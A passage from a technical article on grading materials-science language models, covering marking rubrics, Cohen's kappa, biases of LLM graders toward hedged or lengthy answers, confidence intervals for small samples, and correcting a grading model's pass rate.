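Under this rule, the turtle shell answer passes because the point about energy still holds if the shell is described as "porous". It would fail if the question asked how stiff the shell is, because engineers calculate stiffness differently for hollow and porous shells.

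How borderline answers are counted can decide a model's score. For the long answers in MSQA, their materials-science test, Cheung and colleagues used a middle category, "mostly correct", for answers that reach the right conclusion with minor slips or omissions. GPT-4o, the grader, rated 37 of one small DeepSeek model's 1,757 answers "correct" and 1,026 "mostly correct". Cheung and colleagues count both as passes, which gives the model a score of 60.5%. Counting only "correct" answers would give 2.1%.

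The human graders also followed written guidelines. They first decided whether the question itself was sound, then ticked a reason for every answer they marked below "correct", such as a factual error, unclear logic or a missing detail. When two graders disagree, these reasons show whether they dispute a fact or the marking rule.

A grader may read "hollow" more charitably in a reply they know comes from the specialised model than in one from the base model. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a good safeguard, in which five experts relabelled a sample of grading models' decisions without seeing the original label or the name of the tested model. Hiding the original label matters because a second grader who sees it may go along with it.

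Removing the models' names may not hide which model wrote a reply. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas without seeing the systems' names, but each idea kept its original format, which could hint at its origin. Materials models can leave clearer traces, such as LlaSMol's special tags and the invented "previous study" in replies from an early BioinspiredLLM. An evaluator can remove the tags but must keep the invented study, because it is one of the faults graders look for. The evaluator should also shuffle the replies so that nobody grades all of one model's answers in a row.

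### Agreement beyond chance

To find out how far the marks depend on the grader, two people can grade the same replies independently. Suppose they judge whether each of 50 explanations is sound:

| | Grader 2: sound | Grader 2: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: sound | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| Grader 1: unsound | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 46 | 4 | 50 |

They agree on 46 of the 50, or 92%. But two graders who each called 92% of explanations sound without reading them would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

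κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both graders would say "sound" by chance in 0.92 × 0.92 of cases and "unsound" in 0.08 × 0.08, so pₑ is 0.853. Kappa is then (0.920 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a common convention, values between 0.2 and 0.4 are fair and those above 0.6 are substantial.

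Kappa is low here because unsound explanations are rare. Both graders called two explanations unsound, and they disagreed on four others. If they had agreed on 23 sound and 23 unsound explanations and disagreed on the other four in the same way, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table, not just kappa or the percentage.

With so few unsound cases, one verdict can change kappa a lot. If grader 2 had agreed with grader 1 that one more explanation was unsound, kappa would have been 0.63 instead of 0.46. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports a similar problem in law. Several language models reached fair agreement with an expert on 30 documents, but the confidence intervals showed that these scores were unreliable.

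Agreement also doesn't prove that the graders are right. In *Rubricon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged the same replies eight times, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the grading criteria, with an average kappa of 0.943. A grader that made the same mistake every time would be even more consistent. Two people can also share a misconception, so they should settle disagreements by checking the source. They should keep their original marks, because kappa calculated after a discussion would be misleadingly high.

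### How grading models did in 2025

Because experts are slow and expensive, Cheung and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade MSQA's long answers against reference answers, following a written rubric. Its judgements matched those of human graders in 77.38% of cases, a percentage that requires at least 84 judgements (65 matches out of 84). If "correct" and "mostly correct" were counted as different verdicts, some of the mismatches would not have affected the reported scores, since both count as passes.

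Cheung and colleagues also tried a cheaper grader, GPT-4o-mini, which passed far more answers. The table shows the share of each model's answers that passed. GPT-4o graded two sets of answers, one written from the question alone and the other with relevant passages from papers.

| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-4o, question alone | GPT-4o, with passages | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Llama3 | 60.50% | 85.71% | 96.07% |
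| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.28% | 87.48% | 95.11% |
| Phi-4-mini | 46.39% | 51.28% | 92.26% |

Cheung and colleagues do not specify which set of answers GPT-4o-mini graded. If it graded the first set, it was 36 percentage points more generous than GPT-4o to the DeepSeek model. If it graded the second, which the models wrote with passages, the gap was 10 points. For Phi-4-mini, the gap is at least 41 points whichever set it graded. The first set is more likely, because GPT-4o-mini passed 77.18% of the answers from a fourth model, Llama-3-8B, while GPT-4o passed 85.20% of that model's answers in the second set. It would be odd for GPT-4o-mini to be stricter than GPT-4o on Llama-3-8B when it was more generous to DeepSeek and Phi-4-mini.

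GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked the three models in the same order when grading the first set. But the gap between the best and worst models was 14 points with GPT-4o and only 4 with GPT-4o-mini, so grading with GPT-4o-mini alone would have hidden most of the difference.

GPT-4o-mini favoured long answers and accepted vague ones. For a question about how a particular hydrogen bond affects the shape and stability of a molecule, it passed a general account of hydrogen bonding. It also passed an answer that called the compound Li₄SnS₄ an anode material, an error that GPT-4o caught. Li₄SnS₄ is a solid electrolyte, which carries lithium ions between a battery's electrodes, one of which is the anode.

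The rubric allows extra information that does not conflict with the reference answer, so a grader could follow the rubric and still pass a fabricated mechanism that the reference answer doesn't mention, such as the film in reply 5.

GPT-4o made the opposite mistake on a test with answer options. In *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science*, Bajan and Lambard (2025) used it to mark about 37,000 replies to questions from MaScQA, the test built from Indian engineering exams. They checked its marks for four models by hand, looking only at the chosen letter for questions with options.

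GPT-4o's marks agreed with the human graders' marks 95.5% of the time overall and 92.5% of the time for Llama-2-7B, a small model. But the disagreements on Llama-2-7B were 48 correct answers that GPT-4o had marked wrong, and counting them as correct raised the model's score from 85 to 133 out of 644, or from 13% to 21%.

Some of these replies had the right letter and a wrong explanation. One question asked how the electrical behaviour of mercury changes as it cools to 3 kelvin. The correct option, C, was "conductor to superconductor". Llama-2-7B chose C but described a change from conductor to insulator. GPT-4o graded this reply as incorrect, which was a mistake only if the mark is for the letter alone.

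Bajan and Lambard then wrote a longer prompt that told GPT-4o to accept an answer only if any reasoning was also correct. This should have increased its disagreements with human graders who ignored the reasoning, but for Llama-2-7B's answers the disagreements fell from 48 to 15. GPT-4o probably did not apply the new condition strictly, so a grading model may not follow a rule even when the prompt states it.

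With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini made 41 errors when grading GPT-4's answers, compared with 11 for GPT-4o. It often rejected a correct answer because the reply didn't include the option letter. The small model was too lenient with long explanations and too strict with exam answers, so an evaluator can't correct for both by raising or lowering every mark.

### How grading models do in 2026

In several recent tests on scientific work, grading models agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. For *InsightPro*, the average correlation between GPT-6 Astra's scores and the experts' was 0.59, compared with 0.57 between experts (1 would be a perfect match). A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on which of two research reports was better 68% of the time, while two experts agreed 58%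 of the time. That test used only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% is 54% to 80%.

These results partly reflect how little the experts agreed. They were judging research ideas and reports, which have no answer key, so agreement should be higher on exam questions. However, a grader of explanations has to judge soundness, which the experts found hardest to agree on. It was also the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

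Grading models are better at comparing models than at judging single replies. In a second paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, which is about planning experiments, not statistics exams, two researchers with chemistry training graded 60 samples of models' reasoning. The grading model's average scores for how well each model made predictions correlated with the two researchers' at 0.86 and 0.92. For individual samples, the correlations were only 0.59 and 0.72, and the researchers' correlation with each other was 0.65. A grading model may therefore rank two materials models fairly and still mislabel many of their explanations.

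Grading models are still too lenient in some tests. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings. The experts rated weak ideas harshly, but the models rated almost every idea as acceptable. The models included DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models.

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports the same pattern for solutions to physics problems, even when the graders had a mark scheme. A line fitted to the marks predicts that a solution that people gave 0 would get 31 from OpenAI's o3, the model closest to the human graders, and 88 from its older o1. Both models are also old.

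An evaluator can test whether a grading model takes the reasoning into account at all. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use 500 maths and science questions, each with a better and a worse answer. The reasoning in the better answer has been deliberately broken but its final result is still right, so a good grader should now prefer the other answer. For the copper question, the evaluator could keep "49 MPa" but add the false claim that smaller grains let dislocations travel further, then check whether the mark for the explanation falls.

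Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a new kind of grader that returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. These models cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models but were more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99% to 42%.

### The penalty for "probably"

Hedging can also affect a reply's mark. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, took 2,000 model answers to general-knowledge questions that people had already marked right or wrong. They made one version of each answer with a phrase of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and another with a phrase of confidence. Five language models then graded every version against a reference answer. The verdicts should have stayed the same, because the added phrases did not change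 the facts.

The table shows how often four of the graders accepted right answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Grader | No added phrase | Phrase of confidence | Phrase of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

GPT-4o graded answers more strictly when they sounded unsure. It rejected an extra 19% of right answers, and it caught 88.6% of wrong ones instead of 82.1%. GPT-4-turbo did not penalise doubt, and neither did people. On samples of 100 answers, human graders were 87.3% accurate with no added phrase, 87.3% with a confident one and 87.0% with a doubtful one.

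About a fifth of the phrases expressing doubt were stronger than "probably", such as "I don't know", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "seems unlikely". A grader could reasonably read these as declining to answer or rejecting the answer, so the penalty for a mild hedge may be smaller. Warning the graders about such phrases, or asking them to reason first, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

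Lee and colleagues' graders had a reference answer, so a word like "probably" gave them no further evidence about whether a choice was right. Without a reference answer, they would have had some reason to distrust hedged answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%.

In the closest later test, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 351 pairs of answers so that the better answer sounded less confident and the worse one more confident. They then counted how often grading models that had originally preferred the better answer changed their choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 5.9% of cases, OpenAI's o4-mini in 10.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 35.3%. Three of the four models fine-tuned for grading did worse still, at 44–68%.

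This supports Lee and colleagues' finding but is not a strict replication. The graders had to choose between two answers without a reference. Some would also have changed their choice if simply shown the same pair again. Lukassen and colleagues measure and subtract this effect in their tests, which cover newer graders such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not hedging.

The penalty for hedging could distort a comparison between a specialised model and its base model, because a model trained on research papers may pick up their cautious wording. Suppose the specialised model hedges 40% of its right answers and the base model 10%, and the grader wrongly rejects an extra 19% of hedged right answers. The specialised model would then lose 7.6% of its right answers to the penalty and the base model 1.9%, even if their answers were equally good.

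An evaluator can measure the penalty for hedging by adding "probably" to copies of some correct replies and having the grading model mark both versions. Marking the unchanged replies twice shows how many verdicts change by chance. To guard against the penalty, the evaluator can have a program mark the answer letter, and can remove words like "probably" before the model grades the explanation. Conditions such as "if the coefficient is close to 0.071" should stay, because they are part of the content.

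### Marking the seven replies

The scheme below keeps the three judgements apart:

- Choice: right, wrong, undecided or abstained, according to the key.
- Confidence: the model's own words, with a note on whether any hedge is useful, that is, points to a real gap in the question. This column has no mark, because only many replies together can show whether the confidence is warranted.
- Explanation: sound if every claim on which the answer depends is supported and the claims lead to the chosen option, flawed if not, and "none" if the reply gives no reason for its choice.

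The last column shows a combined score, which is 1 only if the chosen answer is right, the explanation is sound and there is no needless hedging.

| Reply | Choice | Confidence | Explanation | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "B: 0.071 × (1000 − 316) = 49 MPa." | right | plain statement | sound | 1 |
| 2: "Certainly B." | right | "certainly" | none | 0 |
| 3: "Probably B, though the relation fails for very small grains." | right | "probably", with a needless caveat | none | 0 |
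| 4: "B or C." | undecided | needless hedge | none | 0 |
| 5: "B, because an iron carbide film forms at the grain boundaries." | right | plain statement | flawed | 0 |
| 6: "Certainly C." | wrong | "certainly" | none | 0 |
| 7: "I cannot tell which option is right." | abstained | not applicable | none | 0 |

Judged by the letter alone, four of the seven replies are right. Only one passes the strict test.

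### One score or three

The case for a combined score is that a user needs every part of a reply to be right. A metallurgist who reads reply 5 gets the correct figure and a misleading suggestion, and may act on both. A combined score is also hard to raise by guessing, since a correct letter chosen by luck gets no credit without a sound reason. Two-tier classroom tests follow the same principle.

But the strict score gives 0 to six very different replies, so a developer could not tell from it whether a model needs to learn more materials science, stop inventing mechanisms or show its working. A program can mark the letters almost without error, but if two experts reach a kappa of only 0.46 on the explanations, the combined score is uncertain too. The score is also unfair if the prompt never asked for an explanation, because a correct reply of just "B" would fail even though it followed the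 instructions.

Separate scores avoid these problems. The accuracy figure stays comparable with other tests, and the evaluator can report the graders' agreement for each column. However, separate averages do not show whether the faults occur in the same replies. Suppose two models each choose the right option on 80 of 100 questions and give a sound explanation on 80. The first model has 80 fully correct replies if its wrong choices and unsound explanations occur in the same 20 replies, while the second has only 60 if they occur in different replies.

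The evaluator can solve this by recording all three judgements for every reply and counting how often each combination occurs. The evaluator can then calculate a strict score from these records at any time, but could not recover the three judgements from a score of 0 alone.

A correct answer with a fabricated mechanism, such as reply 5, gets 0 under the strict score, whereas separate scores record a right choice and a flawed explanation. The mercury reply that GPT-4o marked wrong is a similar case. Separate scores would have been consistent with both GPT-4o's mark and the marks of the people who looked only at the answer letter.

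With separate scores, a correct answer gets its mark for the choice however it is hedged. Under the strict score, a correct hedged answer passes only if the hedge is useful. "Probably B: 0.071 × (1000 − 316) = 49 MPa, though the relation fails for very small grains" would get 0 because the caveat is needless, even though the calculation is correct. If the question had left out the coefficient, "B: 0.071 × (1000 − 316) = 49 MPa, if the coefficient is close to 0.071" would pass. The strict score therefore depends on the grader's view of the hedge, which is a particular risk with a grading model that tends to mark hedged answers down.

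Neither approach can identify a correct but overconfident answer from one reply. "Certainly B" fails the strict test because it gives no reason, not because of the word "certainly". If the model had added the calculation, the reply would pass, even if half of the model's other "certain" answers were wrong. Separate scores at least record the word, so the evaluator can later check how often the model is right when it uses it.

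## What a small hand-checked sample can establish

Checking explanations claim by claim is slow, so most evaluators have experts read only a few dozen replies. Suppose experts draw 20 of a specialised model's replies at random and find that 17 have the right option. The model's score is 85%, but another 20 questions of the same kind would probably give a different figure. The experts want to know the model's true rate, which is the share of all such questions it would get right.

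### The range around a score

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the sample. Evaluators usually want a 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For counts of right and wrong answers, a good choice is the interval that E. B. Wilson published in 1927. It contains every rate θ that satisfies

|p̂ − θ| ≤ z √(θ(1 − θ)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate. Solving for θ gives the two ends of the interval:

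(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 17 right out of 20, the middle of the interval is (0.85 + 0.096)/1.192, or 0.794. The margin is 1.96 × 0.0937/1.192, or 0.154. The score is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 64% to 95%, so it could have come from a model that gets anywhere from one answer in three to one in twenty wrong.

For a planned margin of m either way, the number of answers needed is roughly

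n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

If the expected accuracy p is 80%, the formula gives:

| Margin either way | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 |
| 5 points | 246 |
| 3 points | 683 |

With 50 replies, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many replies. At ten minutes per reply, an expert would need 41 hours to read 246 replies.

### Which interval suits a small test

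Many evaluators use a simpler interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach and treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, for models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers thousands of times, were also too narrow.

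Wilson's interval performed well, and so did a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as those based on the central limit theorem (CLT).

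The methods differ most when a model gets nearly everything right:

| Method | 17 right out of 20 | 20 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 69% to 101% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 64% to 95% | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all accuracies equally likely | 64% to 95% | 84% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 63% to 96% | 81% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 62% to 97% | 83% to 100% |

If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the CLT interval has zero width, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model never errs. But for 50 correct answers out of 100, the CLT and Wilson intervals both run from about 40% to 60%.

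The dispute is partly about which test sizes the central limit theorem (CLT) suits. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept using the CLT for tests of that size. But one of Miller's examples is a programming test with 164 questions, and hand-checked samples are even smaller.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) confirms Bowyer and colleagues' main point that the CLT interval is erratic in small samples. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%, though it fell to 89% in one extreme case with 11 answers. The paper favours the slightly wider Agresti–Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%.

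*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulated tests of 15 to 100 items and recommends Wilson's interval for a single right-or-wrong score. It also strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

### What a few replies can show

If the experts read 30 explanations and find no fabricated mechanism, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 10%. The rule gives this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of explanations read. It approximates the rate p at which a sample would be clean only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A model that invented a mechanism in one explanation out of ten would still produce 30 clean ones about 4% of the time.

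Wilson's interval gives a slightly higher limit, 11%, because it allows for error in both directions. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of the advice that language models give, found no cases of a fault in 65 replies and used Wilson's interval to set a limit of 5.6%, where the rule of three would give 4.6%. To show that a fault occurs in fewer than 1% of replies, the experts would need to check about 300 replies and find the fault in none of them.

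Finding a fault in a small sample is much more informative than finding none. One fabricated mechanism, if the grader has identified it correctly, shows that the model can invent mechanisms, but not how often it does.

A few failures can also refute a strong claim. If a developer claims that a model is 99% reliable and experts find three failures in 20 randomly chosen replies, the claim is hard to sustain, because a model that reliable would fail three or more times in only about 0.1% of such samples. A single failure would be weak evidence against the claim, because about 18% of such samples would contain at least one.

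A small sample can also reveal what kinds of error a model makes. Thirty replies have a 79% chance of including a fault that affects one reply in twenty, and a 96% chance of including one that affects one in ten. Reading them also tests the marking rules. If a reply in the first batch describes a turtle shell as "hollow", an expert can decide how to mark it before anyone grades the rest. Reading the replies may also reveal correct answers that the scoring program failed to read.

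Some tasks need far more replies:

- **Ranking similar models.** If one model is right 85% of the time and another 80%, and each answers its own set of 50 questions, the weaker one will score higher about one time in five.
- **Measuring rare faults.** A fault that affects 1% of replies has only a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 50.
- **Scoring subgroups.** If ten of the 50 questions are about ceramics and the model gets eight of them right, its true rate on ceramics could be anywhere from 49% to 94%.
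- **Establishing calibration.** If a model writes "certainly" in 12 replies and 11 are right, the true rate for its "certain" answers could be anywhere from 65% to 99%.

### Two models on the same questions

To find out whether specialised training helped, an evaluator should give both models the same questions and compare their answers one question at a time. Hard questions tend to defeat both models, so a paired comparison removes some of the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a specialised model and its base model answer the same 50 questions:

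| | Base model right | Base model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model right | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| Specialised model wrong | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The specialised model scores 82% and the base model 70%, a gain of 12 points. The exact McNemar test measures how likely a gain at least this large would be if the two models were equally accurate. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with Meta's Llama 3.1. The test excludes the 38 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong, because these don't favour either model.

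On the other 12 questions, exactly one model was right. If neither model were better, each of these questions would be like a coin toss. The chance of nine or more heads in 12 tosses is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. Doubling this figure to include equally lopsided results in favour of the base model gives a p-value of 0.15. Two equally good models would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a gain as established.

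A p-value of 0.15 does not show that the training failed, because the sample is consistent with a large improvement as well as with none. For paired right-or-wrong answers, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which here runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 25. If 100 questions had produced the same proportions, with 18 disagreements in favour of the specialised model and 6 against, the p-value would have been 0.02.

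The exact test is somewhat conservative in small samples, meaning its p-values tend to be too high. Arawjo prefers a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of 0.09 here, still above 0.05. The number of disagreements matters more than the choice of variant. With five or fewer, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if every disagreement favours the same model.

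Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ between two models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ω² measures how much the gap between the two models' expected scores varies from question to question. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score varies across repeated answers to the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs for each model.

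In Miller's example, where ω² is 1/9 and the models' answers don't vary between runs, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. Another of Miller's examples adds a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model. With those values, a single run on 50 questions would reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Ten runs per question would reduce that to about 15 points. A program can easily mark the resulting 500 answer letters per model, but few experts could read 500 explanations.

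Even a full benchmark may be too small to rank models with similar scores. On the 330 FrontierMat problems, GPT-6-Astra scored 53.7% and GPT-6-Sol 51.4%. This difference is not statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues describe such differences as unresolved.

### Fifty answers from MSQA

Language models wrote the questions and answers in the MSQA test. To check them, Cheung and colleagues drew 50 question-answer pairs at random and asked two doctoral students in materials science to judge independently whether each answer was correct, relevant and coherent. They report that 92.86% of the answers met all three criteria.

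No whole number out of 50 gives that percentage, since 46 would be 92% and 47 would be 94%. Counting each student's verdicts separately doesn't help, because 92 or 93 out of 100 doesn't match either. The figure fits 39 out of 42, or 78 out of 84, which would be two verdicts on each of 42 answers. The students may have left out eight answers, but that is a guess. If they did, the reason would matter, because answers that experts find hard to judge may be wrong more often than the rest.

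If 46 of the 50 answers passed, the Wilson interval runs from about 81% to 97%. With 39 out of 42, it would be about 81% to 98%, so the unclear denominator makes little difference to the range. Across all 1,757 answers, a true pass rate of 81% to 97% would mean that about 55 to 330 are faulty.

The check is good evidence that most of MSQA's reference answers are sound. It is too small to show that the test can distinguish between models whose scores differ by a few points, since up to a fifth of the reference answers may be faulty.

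### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation from sampling replies. It assumes that the replies are a random sample, that each adds independent information and that the graders marked them correctly. If any of these assumptions is false, the real uncertainty is greater than the interval indicates.

Random selection is easy to get wrong. A steel specialist who picks 20 familiar questions learns how the model does on steel, and an expert who picks the most interesting replies may end up with the strangest ones. Numbering all the replies and having a program draw from the list at random avoids both problems.

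Experts who read only the replies with a wrong letter will miss fabricated explanations in correct answers, which an accuracy score also misses. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 8 of those correct answers rest on a fabricated mechanism, experts who read only the 20 wrong answers would find none of the 8.

Related questions give less information than the same number of independent questions. Suppose an evaluator takes five questions from each of ten papers, and the marks for questions from the same paper have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the score is then 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, times what it would be for independent questions, so the 50 answers give about as much information as 17 independent ones. The same applies to copies of one question with the options reordered.

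Miller measured the effect of grouping in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for it made the standard error three times as large. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with Miller's correction, the intervals are too narrow when the sample is small. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable intervals. The simplest solution is to take one question from each paper.

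The McNemar test also assumes independent pairs. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applies it to 500 pairs of runs, five from each of 100 programming tasks. Because pairs from the same task are related, the paper also reports how many tasks gained and how many lost.

Repeated runs can make a result look more precise than it is. If a model answers 20 questions ten times each and gets 170 of the 200 replies right, treating the replies as independent gives a confidence interval of 79% to 89%, even though the sample contains only 20 questions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on strategic games, found that intervals that allow for such repetition were typically about four times as wide as those that ignore it.

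*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between runs from the variation due to the choice of questions. In one example, model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52, and each model gives the same answers on every run. Rerunning the test would show no variation, but a different 100 questions could easily put A ahead.

More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from a model changing its answers between runs. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, variation between runs is usually the larger part of the uncertainty, so averaging several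 runs can make a difference between the models much easier to detect.

Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute. Answers vary less between runs, but the scores on different questions can spread further apart. Miller advises against lowering it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature.

Grader error can matter as much as sample size. If an expert catches only four in five fabricated mechanisms, the upper limit on the true fabrication rate after 30 apparently clean replies rises from about 10% to about 12%. The interval also doesn't account for disputes over what counts as a fault, and two experts with low agreement (kappa) may count quite different numbers of faults in the same replies.

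### Correcting a grading model's pass rate

A hand-checked sample can also be used to measure the errors of a grading model that has marked far more explanations. Suppose a grading model passes 80% of 1,000 explanations. Experts draw 55 at random and judge 40 good and 15 bad. The grading model had passed 38 of the good ones (95%) and 6 of the bad ones (40%).

If g is the true share of good explanations, the pass rate should be

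0.80 = 0.95g + 0.40(1 − g).

Solving this gives g = 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. The grading model's pass rate was 7 points too high because it passed so many bad explanations.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and adds an interval that allows for uncertainty about both the pass rate and the grading model's errors. In the example, the interval runs from about 56% to 90%.

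The experts judged 40 of 55 replies good, which also gives 73%, with a Wilson interval of 60% to 83%. That interval is narrower than the one for the corrected estimate, so using this grading model made the estimate less precise, even though it marked 1,000 replies. The correction divides by 0.55, the difference between the two pass rates, which magnifies any error in those rates.

Lee and colleagues work out when a grading model is accurate enough to be worth using this way. If it is equally reliable on good and bad replies, it has to grade more than about 85% of each correctly, and an even higher share if nearly all the replies are good or nearly all are bad. None of the seven grading models they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini, a much smaller model, was accurate enough on an easier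 test.

The factor of 0.55 also explains how a lenient grading model understates differences between models. If one model gives 20 percentage points more good explanations than another, their pass rates will differ by only 11 points. In the MSQA results, GPT-4o-mini's marks similarly reduced a gap of 14 points to 4.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the experts' result and uses the grading model to adjust it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For a pass rate, it can take the form

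estimate = h + λ(G − s).

Here h is the share of the hand-checked replies that the experts judged good, s is the share of those replies that the grading model passed, and G is the share of all replies that it passed. The weight λ is 1 in the original method. A later version sets it between 0 and 1, closer to 1 when the grading model is more accurate.

If the grading model had passed 84% of all 1,000 explanations but only 80% of the hand-checked ones, the sample would probably contain slightly more weak explanations than the full set. A weight of 1 would add the whole 4-point difference to the estimate, raising it from 73% to 77%.

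How much the grading model helps depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. Arawjo gives this formula for the number of hand-checked replies that the combined data are worth:

N_eff = n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of hand-checked replies and N the total. In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so the 55 replies are worth about 85. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and ignoring the grading model if it is below 0.2. Experts should check at least 15 replies from each model, and preferably 30 or more. They should also use different replies to improve the grading model's prompt, because otherwise the sample will make the grading model look more accurate than it is.

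Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the experts' work in this example, but it depends on random selection. If the experts had deliberately chosen equal numbers of good and bad explanations, h would be 50% and s would be 67.5%. With a weight of 1 and a pass rate of 80%, the estimate would then be 62.5%. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend would still give 73%, because it uses the grading model's separate pass rates for good and bad explanations.

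Both methods matter most when an evaluator compares models, because a grading model may grade their replies differently. Suppose 73% of explanations are good for both a specialised model and its base model, and the grading model passes 95% of the good ones. If it also passes 40% of the base model's bad explanations and 60% of the specialised model's, perhaps because the specialised model's sound more like research papers, the pass rates will be about 80% and 86%. The specialised model would then appear to give good explanations more often than its base model, although the true rates are the same.

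Arawjo shows that this can happen even when a grading model agrees well with people. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average marks had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which counts as substantial agreement. A standard test on the models' marks found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human marks for all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The models had marked one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low. After prediction-powered inference with 30 hand-marked essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant.

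To compare a specialised model with its base model, experts should draw questions at random and check both models' replies to each one. If they check only the specialised model's replies, they cannot tell whether the grading model is equally lenient with the base model.

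## Whether specialisation made the model more reliable

A specialised model can outscore its base model without knowing more about materials. It may have practised the question format during training, seen the papers the questions were based on, or had more room to finish its replies. A fair comparison has to rule out these explanations, and published comparisons usually leave at least one open.

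### What a fair comparison needs

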